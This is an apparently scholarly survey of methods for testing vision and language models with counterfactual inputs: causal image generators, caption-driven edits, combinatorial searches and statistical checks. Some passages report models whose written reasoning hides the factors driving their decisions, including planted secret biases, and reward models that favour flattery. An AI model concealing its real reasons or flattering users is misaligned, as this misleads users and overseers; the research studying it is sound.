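A renderer can draw only what somebody has modelled in 3D, and a tester rarely has such a model of a particular patient's chest. A deep structural causal model learns the image-making function from existing images and can then alter a real one. It treats an image as

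x = f(ε, pa),

where pa is the image's recorded parents, such as the make of scanner, and ε is the noise, which here includes the patient's anatomy. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, set out the usual three steps:

1. Abduction: infer ε from the image and its actual attributes, ε = f⁻¹(x, pa).
2. Action: set the chosen attribute to its new value, and update any attributes that depend on it.
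3. Prediction: decode the same ε with the new attributes pa′, giving x′ = f(ε, pa′).

A one-pixel X-ray might have brightness 100 + 30s + ε, where s is 1 for scanner A and 0 for scanner B, and ε is the variation not due to the scanner. If scanner A produced a brightness of 140 for a patient, then ε = 10. Setting s to 0 and keeping ε gives 110, the brightness the same patient would have had on scanner B. Stammel and colleagues do the same for whole X-rays with a hierarchical variational autoencoder, which has latent variables at several levels.

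The tester has to supply a causal graph showing which attributes affect the image and one another. The tester also has to supply a label for each attribute of each training image. In the graph that Stammel and colleagues used for chest X-rays, scanner type and recorded sex both affect the image but not each other. Their generator needed no diagnoses, but it needed training images from the scanner they wanted to simulate, so it cannot predict the effect of a scanner that nobody has used yet.

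A mistake in the graph can lead to a mistake in the images. If scanner A had mostly older patients and the graph left out age, the model could learn to make a patient look older whenever it switched the scanner to A. Even a correct graph does not determine every counterfactual. Suppose the distribution of ε in the one-pixel example is symmetric around zero. Then a second model, with brightness 130 − ε on scanner A and 100 + ε on scanner B, fits the images and labels exactly as well as the first. Under the second model, a brightness of 140 on scanner A means ε = −10, so the counterfactual on scanner B is 90 instead of 110. Which answer the network gives depends on the kind of function the designer lets it learn. Researchers can test whether counterfactuals are consistent with one another, for example by checking whether changing an attribute and changing it back restores the original image.

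Rasal and colleagues replace the autoencoder with a diffusion model to get sharper images. Their version adds no randomness as it removes noise, so they can also run it backwards, from an image to the noise that would produce it, which they call spatial abduction. The recovered noise mostly records low-level structure, so decoding it with a new attribute can lose high-level features that make the subject recognisable. Semantic abduction adds an encoder that summarises those features in a separate list of numbers, which stays fixed while the diffusion model removes the noise. Dynamic abduction infers a new list at each step to preserve backgrounds and individual details better. The designer must still balance making the requested change fully against keeping the subject recognisable, and the tester must still supply the graph and the attribute labels.

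### Composing an image from separate parts

Some factors are hard to label. Few image collections record an object's shape or texture separately from its class. In the Counterfactual Generative Network, Sauer and Geiger avoid the need for such labels by building the factors into the generator's structure. One network produces a mask m that marks where the object is, another produces the object's surface f, and another produces a background b. A fixed formula combines them:

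x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1 the image shows the surface, and where it is 0 it shows the background. Each network takes its own class label. If the user enters "ostrich" for all three, the result is an ordinary ostrich. If the user enters a strawberry for the surface, the result is an ostrich with the skin of a strawberry. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, there are a billion combinations of labels.

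Sauer and Geiger started all three networks from BigGAN, a pretrained GAN that draws whole images, and then trained each for a separate task. They trained the surface network to match patches cut from the object, and the background network to make the object disappear. A pretrained detector of prominent objects guided the mask and the background. When all three networks received the same label, the combined image also had to resemble BigGAN's image for that label. When they removed the training signal for either the surface or the background, the mask collapsed and one network drew the entire image.

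The researchers used the generated images to train a classifier, not to test one. They gave a ResNet-50 three output layers, one trained to recognise only shape, one only texture and one only background, and averaged the three for its final answer. When shape and texture conflicted, an ordinary ResNet-50 followed shape 21.4% of the time, the shape layer 54.8% and the texture layer 16.7%. ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.0%.

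Sauer and Geiger also measured reliance on backgrounds, using photographs from nine broad classes. Replacing a background typical of the object's class with a random one lowered accuracy by 7.3 points for an ordinary network and by 3.3 points for the network trained on the generated images. The second network's smaller drop came mostly from being 2.8 points less accurate than the ordinary network on typical backgrounds. It was only 1.2 points more accurate on random ones.

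### Control, realism, cost and range

| | 3D renderer | Deep structural causal model | Counterfactual Generative Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Exact for each parameter, though one parameter may affect several properties | Learned, and only as good as the graph and the labels | Learned, with separate inputs for shape, texture and background |
| Realism | Depends on the quality of the meshes, materials and light | Starts from a real image | Lower than that of the GAN it builds on |
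| Cost | Making or buying 3D objects, then rendering | Collecting labelled images, then training | Twelve hours' training on one graphics card, given pretrained networks |
| Range | Anything the software can draw | Attributes recorded in the data | Images with one main object and a distinct background |

Rendering is fast. *PUG* reports about one second per image on a single graphics card, and about an hour for some 200,000 images on 64 cards. The supply of 3D objects is a tighter limit. The collection that Galella and colleagues assembled covers more than 80% of ImageNet's classes of musical instruments, furniture and vehicles, but only about 13% of its mammals, including five of its 118 dog breeds. A tester who needs to know how a classifier handles terriers in poor light may have to get new 3D models of terriers made.

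Learned models don't need meshes, but they are less useful when data are scarce. For example, a hospital that never recorded the make of scanner used for each image can't train a model to change how an image looks from one make to another. The Counterfactual Generative Network needs fewer labels because its designers assumed that every image has one object in front of a background. Sauer and Geiger note that this assumption fails for scenes with several objects and for medical images.

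All of these generators can change only the factors that somebody has included. For example, before Leclerc and colleagues wrote the control for the mug's contents, rendering the mug at every angle and zoom in all 408 environments would have produced only images of an empty mug.

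## Factors proposed in words: edited images and rewritten texts

A tester using an image editor that follows written instructions can fill a pictured mug with water by typing "a mug full of water", without programming a new control as Leclerc and colleagues did. A language model can also write such instructions, including ones the tester would not have thought of. Testers can therefore use words both to list candidate factors and to change them, in texts as well as images.

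### Editing a photograph through its caption

Prabhu and colleagues built *LANCE* in 2023 from models that newer ones have since overtaken, but later methods follow much the same plan. It starts from a photograph with a known label:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph in at least twenty words.
2. A language model changes one element of the caption: the subject, an object, the background, an adjective or the type of image, such as a photo or a painting.
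3. A filter discards the new caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the correct label, or to the words they replace.
4. Stable Diffusion runs in reverse to find noise from which it can reproduce the photograph (inversion).
5. Stable Diffusion runs forwards from that noise with the new caption.
6. Another filter discards images that don't match the change in the caption.
7. The target model classifies the original and the edited image, and the tester compares the results.

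For step 2, the researchers trained a small language model on about 600 edited captions that GPT-3.5 wrote. When they checked 500 of its edits by hand, 89% were of the requested type.

In step 5, changing one word of a prompt can produce an entirely different picture, so the editor copies some of the generator's attention maps from the original image into part of the new run. These maps record how words and regions of the image influence one another. Copying them for longer keeps the result closer to the original. A new background requires a larger change to the image than a new adjective, so *LANCE* tries several copying lengths for each edit.

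The filter in step 6 uses CLIP, which converts images and captions into vectors in a shared space. If I and I′ are the vectors of the original and edited images, and T and T′ those of the captions, the score is

s = (I′ − I) · (T′ − T) / (|I′ − I| |T′ − T|).

This is the cosine of the angle between the change in the image and the change in the caption. It is 1 when the two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. A high score doesn't guarantee that the edit changed only what was requested. If the image had also changed by an equal amount at right angles to the requested change, the score would still be about 0.71.

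Prabhu and colleagues took 50 validation images from each of fifteen ImageNet classes for which networks are known to rely on context. As a control, they inverted and regenerated the photographs without changing the captions. The ResNet-50 was exactly as accurate on these reconstructions as on the originals, so the diffusion process alone does not explain its drop of 5.85 points on the edited images. Three other models also lost accuracy, by 4.2 to 8.0 points. The samples were fairly small, with about 780 edited images. If we treat the originals and the edited images as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the ResNet-50's drop is 1.6 to 10.1 points, though a paired analysis would probably narrow it.

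Replacing a random word of the caption instead of a chosen element lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy by only 1.0 point, which suggests that the choice of edit matters. The chosen edits have no such advantage in top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's top five. Random edits lowered the ResNet-50's top-five accuracy by 3.6 points, and chosen edits lowered it by 2.9.

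Reconstructing an image with its old caption can't show what else an edit changes. The fifteen people who judged whether labels were still plausible also rated how well each edit was carried out. Background edits scored lowest, at 3.3 out of 5, because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region. Damage to the object itself may therefore explain some of the large effect of background edits on predictions. In other images, changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also altered the person's apparent gender and build.

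The most useful results concern single classes. Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar edits within a class and ranked the groups by how much they changed the probability of the correct label. For "dog sled", the ResNet-50 depended on the breed of dog. After an edit replaced the huskies in one photograph with schnauzers, the network no longer recognised the sled, perhaps because few schnauzers pull sleds in the training images. The language model proposed the breeds after the researchers had asked only for changes of subject.

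### Attribute edits in newer benchmarks

*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same plan to semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. Drawing new pixel labels by hand is expensive, so Yin and colleagues wanted to reuse the old ones, which meant that an edit could not move an object's outline. Ordinary editors often fail at this, and may alter the road around a bus when asked only to change the bus's colour. Yin and colleagues restrict each object edit to a mask, restore the original content outside the mask at every step, and use the pixel labels to keep the layout fixed.

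They tested thirteen models from 2017 to 2024 on edited versions of two image collections, Pascal VOC and COCO-Stuff. Their measure is mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that the prediction and the true label share by the number that either of them covers, and then it averages over classes. These are the averages for the thirteen models, in per cent:

| | Pascal VOC | COCO-Stuff |
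|---|---|---|
| Original images | 84.43 | 44.58 |
| Reconstructed, no edit | 83.19 | 43.89 |
| New object colour | 80.47 | 41.92 |
| New object material | 60.04 | 39.15 |
| New weather | 79.64 | 37.47 |
| New image style | 76.15 | 35.59 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that all the models are most vulnerable to a change of material, such as from metal to wood. This is clearly true on Pascal VOC, but on COCO-Stuff, changes of weather and style lowered performance more on average. This may be because a new material affects a single object, while weather and style affect the whole scene, and COCO-Stuff also labels background such as grass and sky. Some material edits may also make the correct label doubtful. For example, a horse made of stone is a statue, and people could disagree about whether a model should label it a horse.

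Newer models were more robust to changes in appearance. Averaged over the four appearance edits on Pascal VOC, PSPNet (2017) kept 82% of the score it had on the reconstructions, and CATSeg (2024), which accepts class names as free text, kept 94%. Newer models had no such advantage when an edit shrank or moved the object. On COCO-Stuff, SEEM (2023) kept 90% of its score and DeepLabV3+ (2018) kept 94%, although SEEM was still more accurate after the edits.

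Training changes that raise a model's test score can also worsen one of its weaknesses. In a further experiment, Yin and colleagues retrained one segmentation model with four standard kinds of data augmentation, which alter training images by, for example, cutting out patches or adding noise. All four raised its score on the reconstructed Pascal images, from 87.52% to between 89.56% and 91.58%, but lowered its score on objects with a new material, from 61.52% to between 48.47% and 56.79%.

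These scores depend on a filter that removes suspicious pixels. Yin and colleagues ran another segmentation model over each edited image and dropped the pixels where its loss was more than twice or less than half the class average. This removes generator faults, but a real weakness in the filtering model also produces a high loss. If the target model shares that weakness, the benchmark will understate it.

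### Editing what the target model cites

A tester can get ideas for what to edit by asking a vision-language model to explain its answers. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) automate this in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. Their system asks the model a question about an image, extracts the visual concepts cited in its explanation, edits each one in the image, and scores how the answer and explanation change. On 120 examples, they found substantial gaps between the concepts that models cited and those that affected their answers.

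Suppose a model classifies a photograph as taken at the seaside and gives the seagulls as the reason. The tester replaces the seagulls with pigeons. If the answer stays the same, the seagulls may have played no part in it. Or the model may have used both the seagulls and the sand, with either cue enough on its own. Editing one concept at a time can't distinguish these cases, so the tester would also have to remove both cues together.

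*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a later version of the method, which uses the recent image editors FLUX.2 and Gemini Image and still checks every edit. A detector and a segmentation model mark the region that should change, and an edit passes only if the image changes enough inside that region and very little outside it.

This approach can only test factors that a model mentions. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for eleven kinds of social bias in five language models and found that bias in the written reasoning correlated only moderately with bias in the answers (below 0.6 in most cases). To find an influence that a model leaves out of its explanations, testers need another source of candidate factors.

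### Paired texts and factors that a model doesn't mention

For texts, a language model can write both versions, which researchers did by hand for the CVs of John and Jennifer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole procedure for language models that write out their reasoning before a yes-or-no decision. They call a factor an unverbalized bias if changing it shifts decisions in one direction more often than in the other, and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flips. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

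They tested three tasks: choosing candidates to interview (1,336 CVs), approving loans (2,500 applications) and admitting students (1,500 applications). For each task, they sorted the inputs into ten groups of similar texts and took three from each group. They gave these thirty texts, without the target model's answers, to the language model o3, which proposed factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, o3 described one change that would strengthen it and one that would weaken it. A cheaper model then wrote both versions of each input. Because the same model wrote both, any change it makes regardless of the factor, such as tidying the grammar, should affect both alike.

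Many of the proposed factors were hard to change alone. To check for this, Arcuschin and colleagues had another language model rate up to 100 pairs per factor on a five-point scale, and dropped the factor unless at least 75% of its pairs scored 4 or 5. This removed 235 of the 556 factors (42%), including 167 of the 257 for CVs. For example, to vary a CV's length, the writing model had added achievements to the long version and deleted them from the short one. To vary a school's prestige, it had sometimes given one candidate a Harvard bachelor's degree and the other a two-year community college degree. A person who rated 75 of the pairs came within one point of the model's rating for 80% of them.

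The researchers then compared decisions using McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs where both versions get the same decision. Suppose that 1,000 pairs produce 60 flips, with 45 approvals only for the version that has the factor and 15 only for the version without it. The acceptance rate differs by 3 points. If the factor had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the statistic

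(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 15

would be this large or larger about once in 10,000 tests. With 115 flips one way and 85 the other, the acceptance rate again differs by 3 points, but the statistic is only 4.5, and chance would produce that about once in 30 tests.

Chance findings are a serious problem when a language model proposes dozens of factors. A tester who used the usual threshold of p < 0.05 on 80 factors that had no effect would expect four false discoveries. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide 0.05 by the number of factors tested (the Bonferroni correction). With 80 factors, the threshold is 0.000625, which the first example would meet and the second would not.

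They also save computation by starting each factor on about 200 inputs and doubling the number at each stage. Each check of the results is another chance for a false discovery, so the early thresholds are much stricter. With 80 factors and half of the inputs used, a result would need p below about 0.0000013 to count as significant. They drop a factor early if, after at least 25 flips, it has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Together these rules save about a third of the computation needed to test everything.

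The procedure found 52 unverbalized biases across seven language models, all released in 2025, with effects of 1.5 to 6.0 points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. Earlier researchers had chosen to test gender and race on the same CVs and found effects of both. The procedure also found new effects. Three models approved loans more often, by 2.1 to 4.8 points, when the application was in correct English, and two approved more when it was in a formal tone. QwQ-32B's interview rate was 4.0 points higher for CVs that mentioned fluent Spanish, which the job did not require.

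Arcuschin and colleagues used strict tests, but about a third of the 95% confidence intervals they report for these effects include zero. The intervals are probably too wide, because they come from a formula for two unrelated samples, which ignores the precision gained from pairing. The measured effects also vary with the wording of the pairs. When the researchers had the pairs for the Spanish factor written three times and tested Gemma 3 12B on each set, they measured effects of 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points. The direction never changed for this factor or for the eight others they checked in the same way.

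Arcuschin and colleagues left some much larger effects out of the 52 because the models openly cited the factors behind them. In the hiring task, changing a candidate's address from a distant country to the city of the job raised one acceptance rate by 20 points, and flawless English raised another by 21.5 points. A tester who wants to know everything a model is sensitive to should keep these factors, then decide which are legitimate. Models also differed in how openly they cited factors. Grok 4.1 Fast had no unverbalized biases in the admissions task, mainly because it discussed most of the candidate factors in its reasoning. Those factors may still have affected its decisions.

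To test whether the method detects known biases, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise some factor in loan applications, either secretly or openly. The method detected 34 of 40 secret biases, each in the right direction, and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. Detection is less reliable for naturally occurring effects, which are smaller. In five complete runs on one model, the method found a gender effect every time, English and formality effects four times, and an ethnicity effect twice.

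### Reward models

A reward model scores the quality of a response to a question. Developers use these scores to train language models, so if a reward model favours long answers, the language model learns to write long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured such preferences in five high-quality reward models. Preferences for length, flattery and overconfidence remained despite earlier work to remove them. The paper also reports new preferences for the style of particular language models and for the order in which answers appear.

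*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for reward model preferences that nobody has listed. It generates explanations in words for why a reward model preferred one response to another, then filters them using counterfactual responses. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six suspected weaknesses, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Training on examples built around such weaknesses improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general ability to judge responses.

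Pairs of responses can also test whether a reward model changes its ranking when it should. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) includes a prompt that gives a language model two responses, their scores and an attribute that might explain the difference in scores. The prompt asks the language model to improve the lower-scoring response on that attribute until it is the better of the two. If the language model succeeds but the reward model's ranking stays the same, the reward model has failed.

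*BiasReducer* (2026) warns that rewrites can also introduce systematic changes unrelated to the intended attribute. It corrects for these statistically, representing each of seven named attributes with one number and using an eighth for whatever the different kinds of rewrite have in common, so that the common part does not count towards any attribute.

### What a list of words leaves out

A name can cover more than one factor. "Fluent in Spanish" may suggest a skill or a candidate's background. Arcuschin and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding French, German or Mandarin to the CVs instead. In a small test on four models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, French and German had little effect, and Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. This suggests the models were not simply rewarding a second language. However, none of these effects passed the full statistical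 procedure, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, which had shown the original Spanish effect.

A short instruction also doesn't specify what else should change along with the factor. If a tester asks for dry weather in a photograph taken in the rain, the instruction leaves unclear whether people's wet hair should become dry too. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) has a vision-language model list the concepts in an image and their downstream effects, so that the edit also dries the hair. In effect, the model writes part of the causal graph. A tester who wants the effect of the weather with everything else held fixed would need an edit that leaves the hair wet.

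A factor may be easy to name but hard to draw. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) needed images that contradict what models usually see, and rejected some of the generated ones. The rejection rates are consistent with image generators tending to produce familiar attributes, although some images were rejected because they were ambiguous or of poor quality. If this tendency explains the rejection rates, generators will do worst on the unusual combinations that testers most need.

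Other factors are never proposed. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that working through captions may exclude changes that are hard to express in words. A twenty-word caption of a football match is unlikely to mention the JPEG compression or the focal length, so a language model that edits captions will rarely propose changing them. The order of two answers is easy to describe, but it isn't a property of either answer, so a method that lists the attributes of each answer would overlook it.

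The instructions to the proposing model narrow the search further. Arcuschin and colleagues asked o3 which features of an application might sway a biased or dishonest human. This is a sensible way to find human prejudices that a language model has absorbed, but it is less likely to find factors that would not sway a person. A tester can add factors by hand, and Arcuschin and colleagues suggest consulting experts or refining the list of factors over several rounds. Their test with planted biases can't measure how much the list misses, because they took the twenty planted factors from the list itself.

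## Searching combinations of factors

Most of the tests described so far, including the caption edits in LANCE, change one factor at a time, so they can miss a failure that needs two changes at once. Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of minivans in ordinary photographs, 3% if the minivan is orange, 3% if there is snow, and 30% if both are true. A tester who changed only the colour or only the weather would find a rise of one point and probably not investigate further. If the two effects added up, the error rate with both changes would be 2 + 1 + 1 = 4%. The other 26 points come from the interaction, the part of the effect that appears only when both factors change.

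Functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA) extends this to any number of factors. If e(z) is the target model's error rate on scenes with the factor values z, we can write

e(z) = e₀ + Σᵢ eᵢ(zᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ eᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) + …

Here e₀ is the average error rate over all combinations, and eᵢ(zᵢ) is how far that average moves when factor i is fixed at zᵢ. The term eᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) is what a pair of values adds beyond e₀ and the two single-factor terms, and further terms cover triples and larger sets. If the factors vary independently, the variances of the terms add up to the total variance of the error rate, so each term accounts for a share of it.

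With the four minivan combinations equally common, the average error rate is 9.5%. Fixing the colour at orange raises the average to 16.5%, so orange contributes 7 points. Snow contributes another 7, and the interaction contributes the remaining 6.5 (9.5 + 7 + 7 + 6.5 = 30). The variances of the three terms are 49, 49 and 42.25, so the interaction accounts for only 30% of the total variance, although it causes 26 of the 28 points that orange and snow together add to the error rate. The term for orange is large because it averages over scenes with and without snow, and orange adds errors almost only in snow. A large term for one factor therefore doesn't mean that changing that factor alone would cause many errors.

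### Covering every triple of values

Computing all the terms exactly takes data on every combination, which is rarely practical. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, picks a smaller set called a covering array. In an array of strength t, every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. For example, three factors with two values each have eight combinations, but four of them (000, 011, 101 and 110) include every pair of values for any two factors. The method assumes that most failures involve only a few factors (*TestifAI*, 2026).

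Metzen and colleagues built a search procedure called PromptAttack on this idea. In their main experiment they looked for minivans that ImageNet classifiers would mistake for other vehicles. They wrote a prompt template with five factors:

- viewpoint (4 values, such as rear)
- size (4 values)
- colour (13 values)
- weather (6 values)
- background (15 values, such as forest or street)

These give 4 × 4 × 13 × 6 × 15 = 18,720 combinations, of which 1,230 were enough to cover every triple. This is close to the minimum, because colour, weather and background alone have 1,170 triples. Stable Diffusion generated 16 images for each of the 1,230, or 19,680 in all. The full set would have needed about 300,000. Metzen and colleagues then ranked the combinations by the classifier's median confidence over the 16 images. They could rank by low confidence in "minivan" or by high confidence in a particular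 wrong answer, and they could use the same images for every wrong answer and every classifier.

One of the top combinations for "snowplow" was a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 such images as snowplows, but changing any one of the factors alone did not mislead it. Metzen and colleagues suggest three reasons: snowplows appear in snowy forests more often than minivans do, they are more often orange, and a rear view doesn't show whether a vehicle has a plough. Their functional ANOVA fits this account, since it took at least three factors together to explain most of the variance in the predicted probability of "snowplow". For "police van", the combination of colour and background was enough for a high score.

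The minivans seem to have been recognisable, since ConvNeXt-B labelled only 1% of the same images "snowplow", compared with 25% for the older network VGG16. Metzen and colleagues also found 16 real photographs that matched the description. The classifiers labelled between six and eight of them "snowplow", so the weakness is not confined to generated images. ConvNeXt-B was wrong on six of the 16, and with so few photographs, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from 15% to 65%. Even the lower end is far above its 1% on the generated images, so those images understated this network's weakness.

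A second experiment was based on a known and offensive error, a photo service's labelling of Black people as gorillas. Metzen and colleagues tested two classifiers on 1,371 of 12,150 combinations of age, gender, region, hair and background, allowing only the answers "homo" and "ape". One classifier chose "ape" for up to 25% of the images in some groups. Most of its worst groups were old African men, while most of the other classifier's worst groups were young Arab women, so a search on one would have given a misleading picture of the other.

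A set that covers every triple can still miss errors. If an error needs all five values, the chance that the required combination is among the 1,230 is only about one in 15. The set can also miss an error that needs only three values, because most triples of colour, weather and background appear in it once, with one viewpoint and one size. If orange, snow and forest appeared only with a front view, the missing plough might have been enough for the model to answer correctly.

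The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides the changes into factors, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for tests that alter an image and a question together. Suppose there are five kinds of image change, each at four strengths, and likewise for the text. If the tester treats the image change as one factor with 20 values and the text change as another, covering every pair takes all 400 combinations. If kind and strength are separate factors, roughly 25 to 30 combinations can be enough. But this smaller set can miss a failure that needs one kind of image change at a particular strength together with one kind of text change, because that failure now depends on three factors.

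To test the ranking, Metzen and colleagues planted errors in a classifier that used CLIP to tell cars from trucks. They gave CLIP three additional descriptions to compare with each image, such as a red car, a car with a forest background and a van, and arranged the scores so that an image was likely to count as a truck only if it matched all three. They did this for 20 combinations of colour, background and type of car, and checked how high the procedure ranked each one among 100. With 16 or more images per combination, the ranking was close to perfect. It stayed reliable when the images were visibly poor but got much worse with a newer version of Stable Diffusion that let the car's colour leak into the background, so following the prompt mattered more here than image quality. The benchmark is easier than the minivan search in one respect, because the procedure ranked all 100 combinations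 and so could not skip one with a planted error.

### Starting from the failures

PromptAttack needs a list of factors and values. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, start from the errors instead:

1. Generate many images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and record how often the classifier makes a given mistake.
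2. Group the misclassified images by the wrong answer and by visual similarity.
3. Have a captioning model describe each group.
4. Generate new images from the description and compare the error rate with the first one.
5. Try shorter versions of the description to see which part matters.

The search found that a ResNet-50 sometimes mistook flies on flowers for bees, and crayfish in nets for chain-link fences. The rate of the crayfish error rose about 3,700-fold, from 0.00047% of images to 1.73%. Such increases look large because the starting rates are tiny. The network labeled only 0.72% of the flies on flowers as bees. These rates exclude milder mistakes, since an error counted only if none of the network's top three answers was close to the right one.

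Finding rare errors also takes many images. Wiles and colleagues generated 9.1 million images to find 20 Persian cats that the network misclassified as snow leopards. They used the captions of those 20 images to identify a green background as a factor, which raised the error rate from 0.00022% to 0.0032%. Snow raised it to 0.016%, but the search had missed this stronger factor, probably because the generator seldom puts a Persian cat in snow unless prompted to. Generators can also produce rare things too often. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 in nature.

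Metzen and colleagues measured this difference in coverage with 40,000 images generated from the prompt "An image of a car" and 40,000 from prompts that named each of 100 combinations equally often. CLIP assigned at least 0.5% of the second set to each combination, where an even spread would be 1%. It assigned less than 0.01% of the first set to at least one combination. A list therefore suits a tester who knows which conditions the model will be used in. Starting from failures can reveal factors that few testers would have listed, such as a net around a crayfish.

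Wiles and colleagues retested two of their findings with other generators and with real photographs. With DALL·E 2, the number of flies classified as bees rose from 0 to 9 of 30 when the prompt mentioned a flower. In photographs from Google, that number rose from 0 to 2 of 30, and the number of crayfish classified as fences rose from 0 to 4 of 30. Neither increase in the photographs would be statistically significant on its own. The researchers also looked for real photographs to match 36 other findings, up to 100 per description. For most of these findings, the error never occurred, with or without the added description, so the photographs could neither confirm nor refute them.

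### Keeping the scenes realistic

A search can also edit a simulator's scene descriptions. In *Causal Scene BERT*, Resnick, Litany and colleagues (2022) tested object detectors for self-driving cars this way. They wrote each simulated scene as a sequence of tokens that recorded the weather, the camera and every vehicle's type, position and rotation. They trained a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens, on many such sequences. To edit a scene, they hid one property and had the model fill in a new value. The model tends to fill in values that were common in similar scenes, so it rarely produces implausible scenes, such as one with a flying truck.

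They made 10,000 single edits, rendered each scene before and after, and scored the detector from 0 to 1 on both versions. They then grouped the edits by type and ranked the groups by how often the detector scored at least 0.2 worse on the version with the property in question. Bicycles ranked worst. The detector scored that much worse with one model of bicycle in 24.4% of 123 edits, and with a Mercedes in 1.0% of 206. Random edits caused large changes more often overall (13.2% against 10.2%), but included more unrealistic scenes that a person would have to remove.

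Knowing which groups of scenes were difficult made the detector easier to repair. Its average precision on bicycles was below 30 out of 100. Training on more scenes that it had handled badly, whatever the cause, raised this to at most 43, while training on more scenes from the difficult groups raised it above 50.

Resnick and colleagues then made 60,000 pairs of edits. Darkening the sky and then inserting a Kawasaki bike lowered the score by at least 0.2 in 62.5% of 72 cases. They could not explain such high rates. The second edits no longer followed the original distribution of scenes, which suggests that the language model had begun to produce unusual ones. To measure how two edits interact, a tester would need four versions of each scene: the original, one with each edit alone, and one with both.

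### Letting results steer the search

The covering array in PromptAttack is fixed before the first image. An adaptive search uses early results to decide what to test next. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), which looks for weaknesses in a small vision-language model, has a simple rule for drawing images from a set S of sources:

pₛ ∝ ε/|S| + (1 − ε) r̂ₛ.

Here pₛ is the probability of drawing from source s, r̂ₛ is its failure rate so far, and ε = 0.35 sets how much of the search is used for exploration. The same rule could be used to choose among combinations of factors. With ten combinations, one failing 30% of the time and the others 2%, about 35% of the tests would go to the first. Without the exploration term, a combination that happened to pass its first few tests would never be tested again.

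Other systems learn how to search. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a model to ask questions that the target model answers wrongly. It found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, and its questions became more complex during training. Rewarding failures can also encourage unanswerable questions, so human judges in *FuzzingRL* (2026) record what share of the generated questions nobody could answer from the image.

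An agent can plan the experiments as well. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave a language model tools to generate and edit images and to query a target model. The agent proposes a property that the target model may rely on, tests it and states a conclusion. A separate step then generates new images with and without the property. If the target model's scores on the two sets do not differ enough, the agent starts another round, up to ten in total. The agent concluded, for example, that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms.

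Li and colleagues tested the agent mainly on 130 models with one planted dependence each, but they also built ten with two. Five of these gave a high score only if both properties were present, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach. The agent found both properties in four of the five, while an agent without the self-check never did. The other five gave a high score if either property was present. The agent found both properties in only one of these, probably because it stopped once it had found the first.

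### Chance findings and fresh samples

A search over many groups will find some that look bad by luck. Suppose a classifier's true error rate is 5% in every group. The probability of four or more errors in 16 images is then

1 − (0.440 + 0.371 + 0.146 + 0.036) ≈ 0.007,

where the numbers in brackets are the probabilities of zero, one, two and three errors. Among 1,230 groups, about nine would show an error rate of 25% or more, although nothing sets them apart. Each would have a description, such as a small purple minivan in the rain, and it is easy to invent a reason after the fact.

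Metzen and colleagues rank by the median, which also gives some protection against such luck. If they had scored each image 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the median would have hidden the snowplow group. It would have been 0, because ViT-B/16 was wrong on only 30% of the images. They avoided this by using the model's confidence as the score. The median probability of "snowplow" in that group was 0.275, which is high for a picture of a minivan even when "minivan" is still the top answer.

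A tester who counts errors could instead apply the Bonferroni correction to all 1,230 groups. The threshold would be 0.05/1,230, or about 0.00004, and a group would need at least seven errors in 16 images to meet it. A group with a true error rate of 30% would have that many only 18% of the time.

Searching first and confirming afterwards is more efficient. If the tester treats any group with four or more errors as a lead, a group with a true error rate of 30% becomes a lead 75% of the time. If there are 20 leads, the tester generates 200 new images for each and corrects for 20 tests instead of 1,230. The significance threshold is then 0.0025, which a group meets with at least 21 errors in 200 images if the usual rate is 5%. A group with a true rate of only 15% would pass about 97% of the time, and confirming all 20 leads takes 4,000 more images. The first 16 images can't count towards the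 200, because the tester chose the group for its bad result on them. A lead that showed 25% by chance will fall back to around 5% on new images.

One of the leads in *Causal Scene BERT* failed such a check. Dark, cloudy weather ranked second among the groups that Resnick and colleagues list, with large changes in 7 of 36 edits, but the detectors did well on the new test scenes they built with that weather. Luck may fully explain the high ranking. At the overall rate of 10.2%, seven or more large changes in 36 edits would occur about 7% of the time, and Resnick and colleagues had compared many groups. The bicycles, with over 120 edits each, proved difficult again in new scenes.

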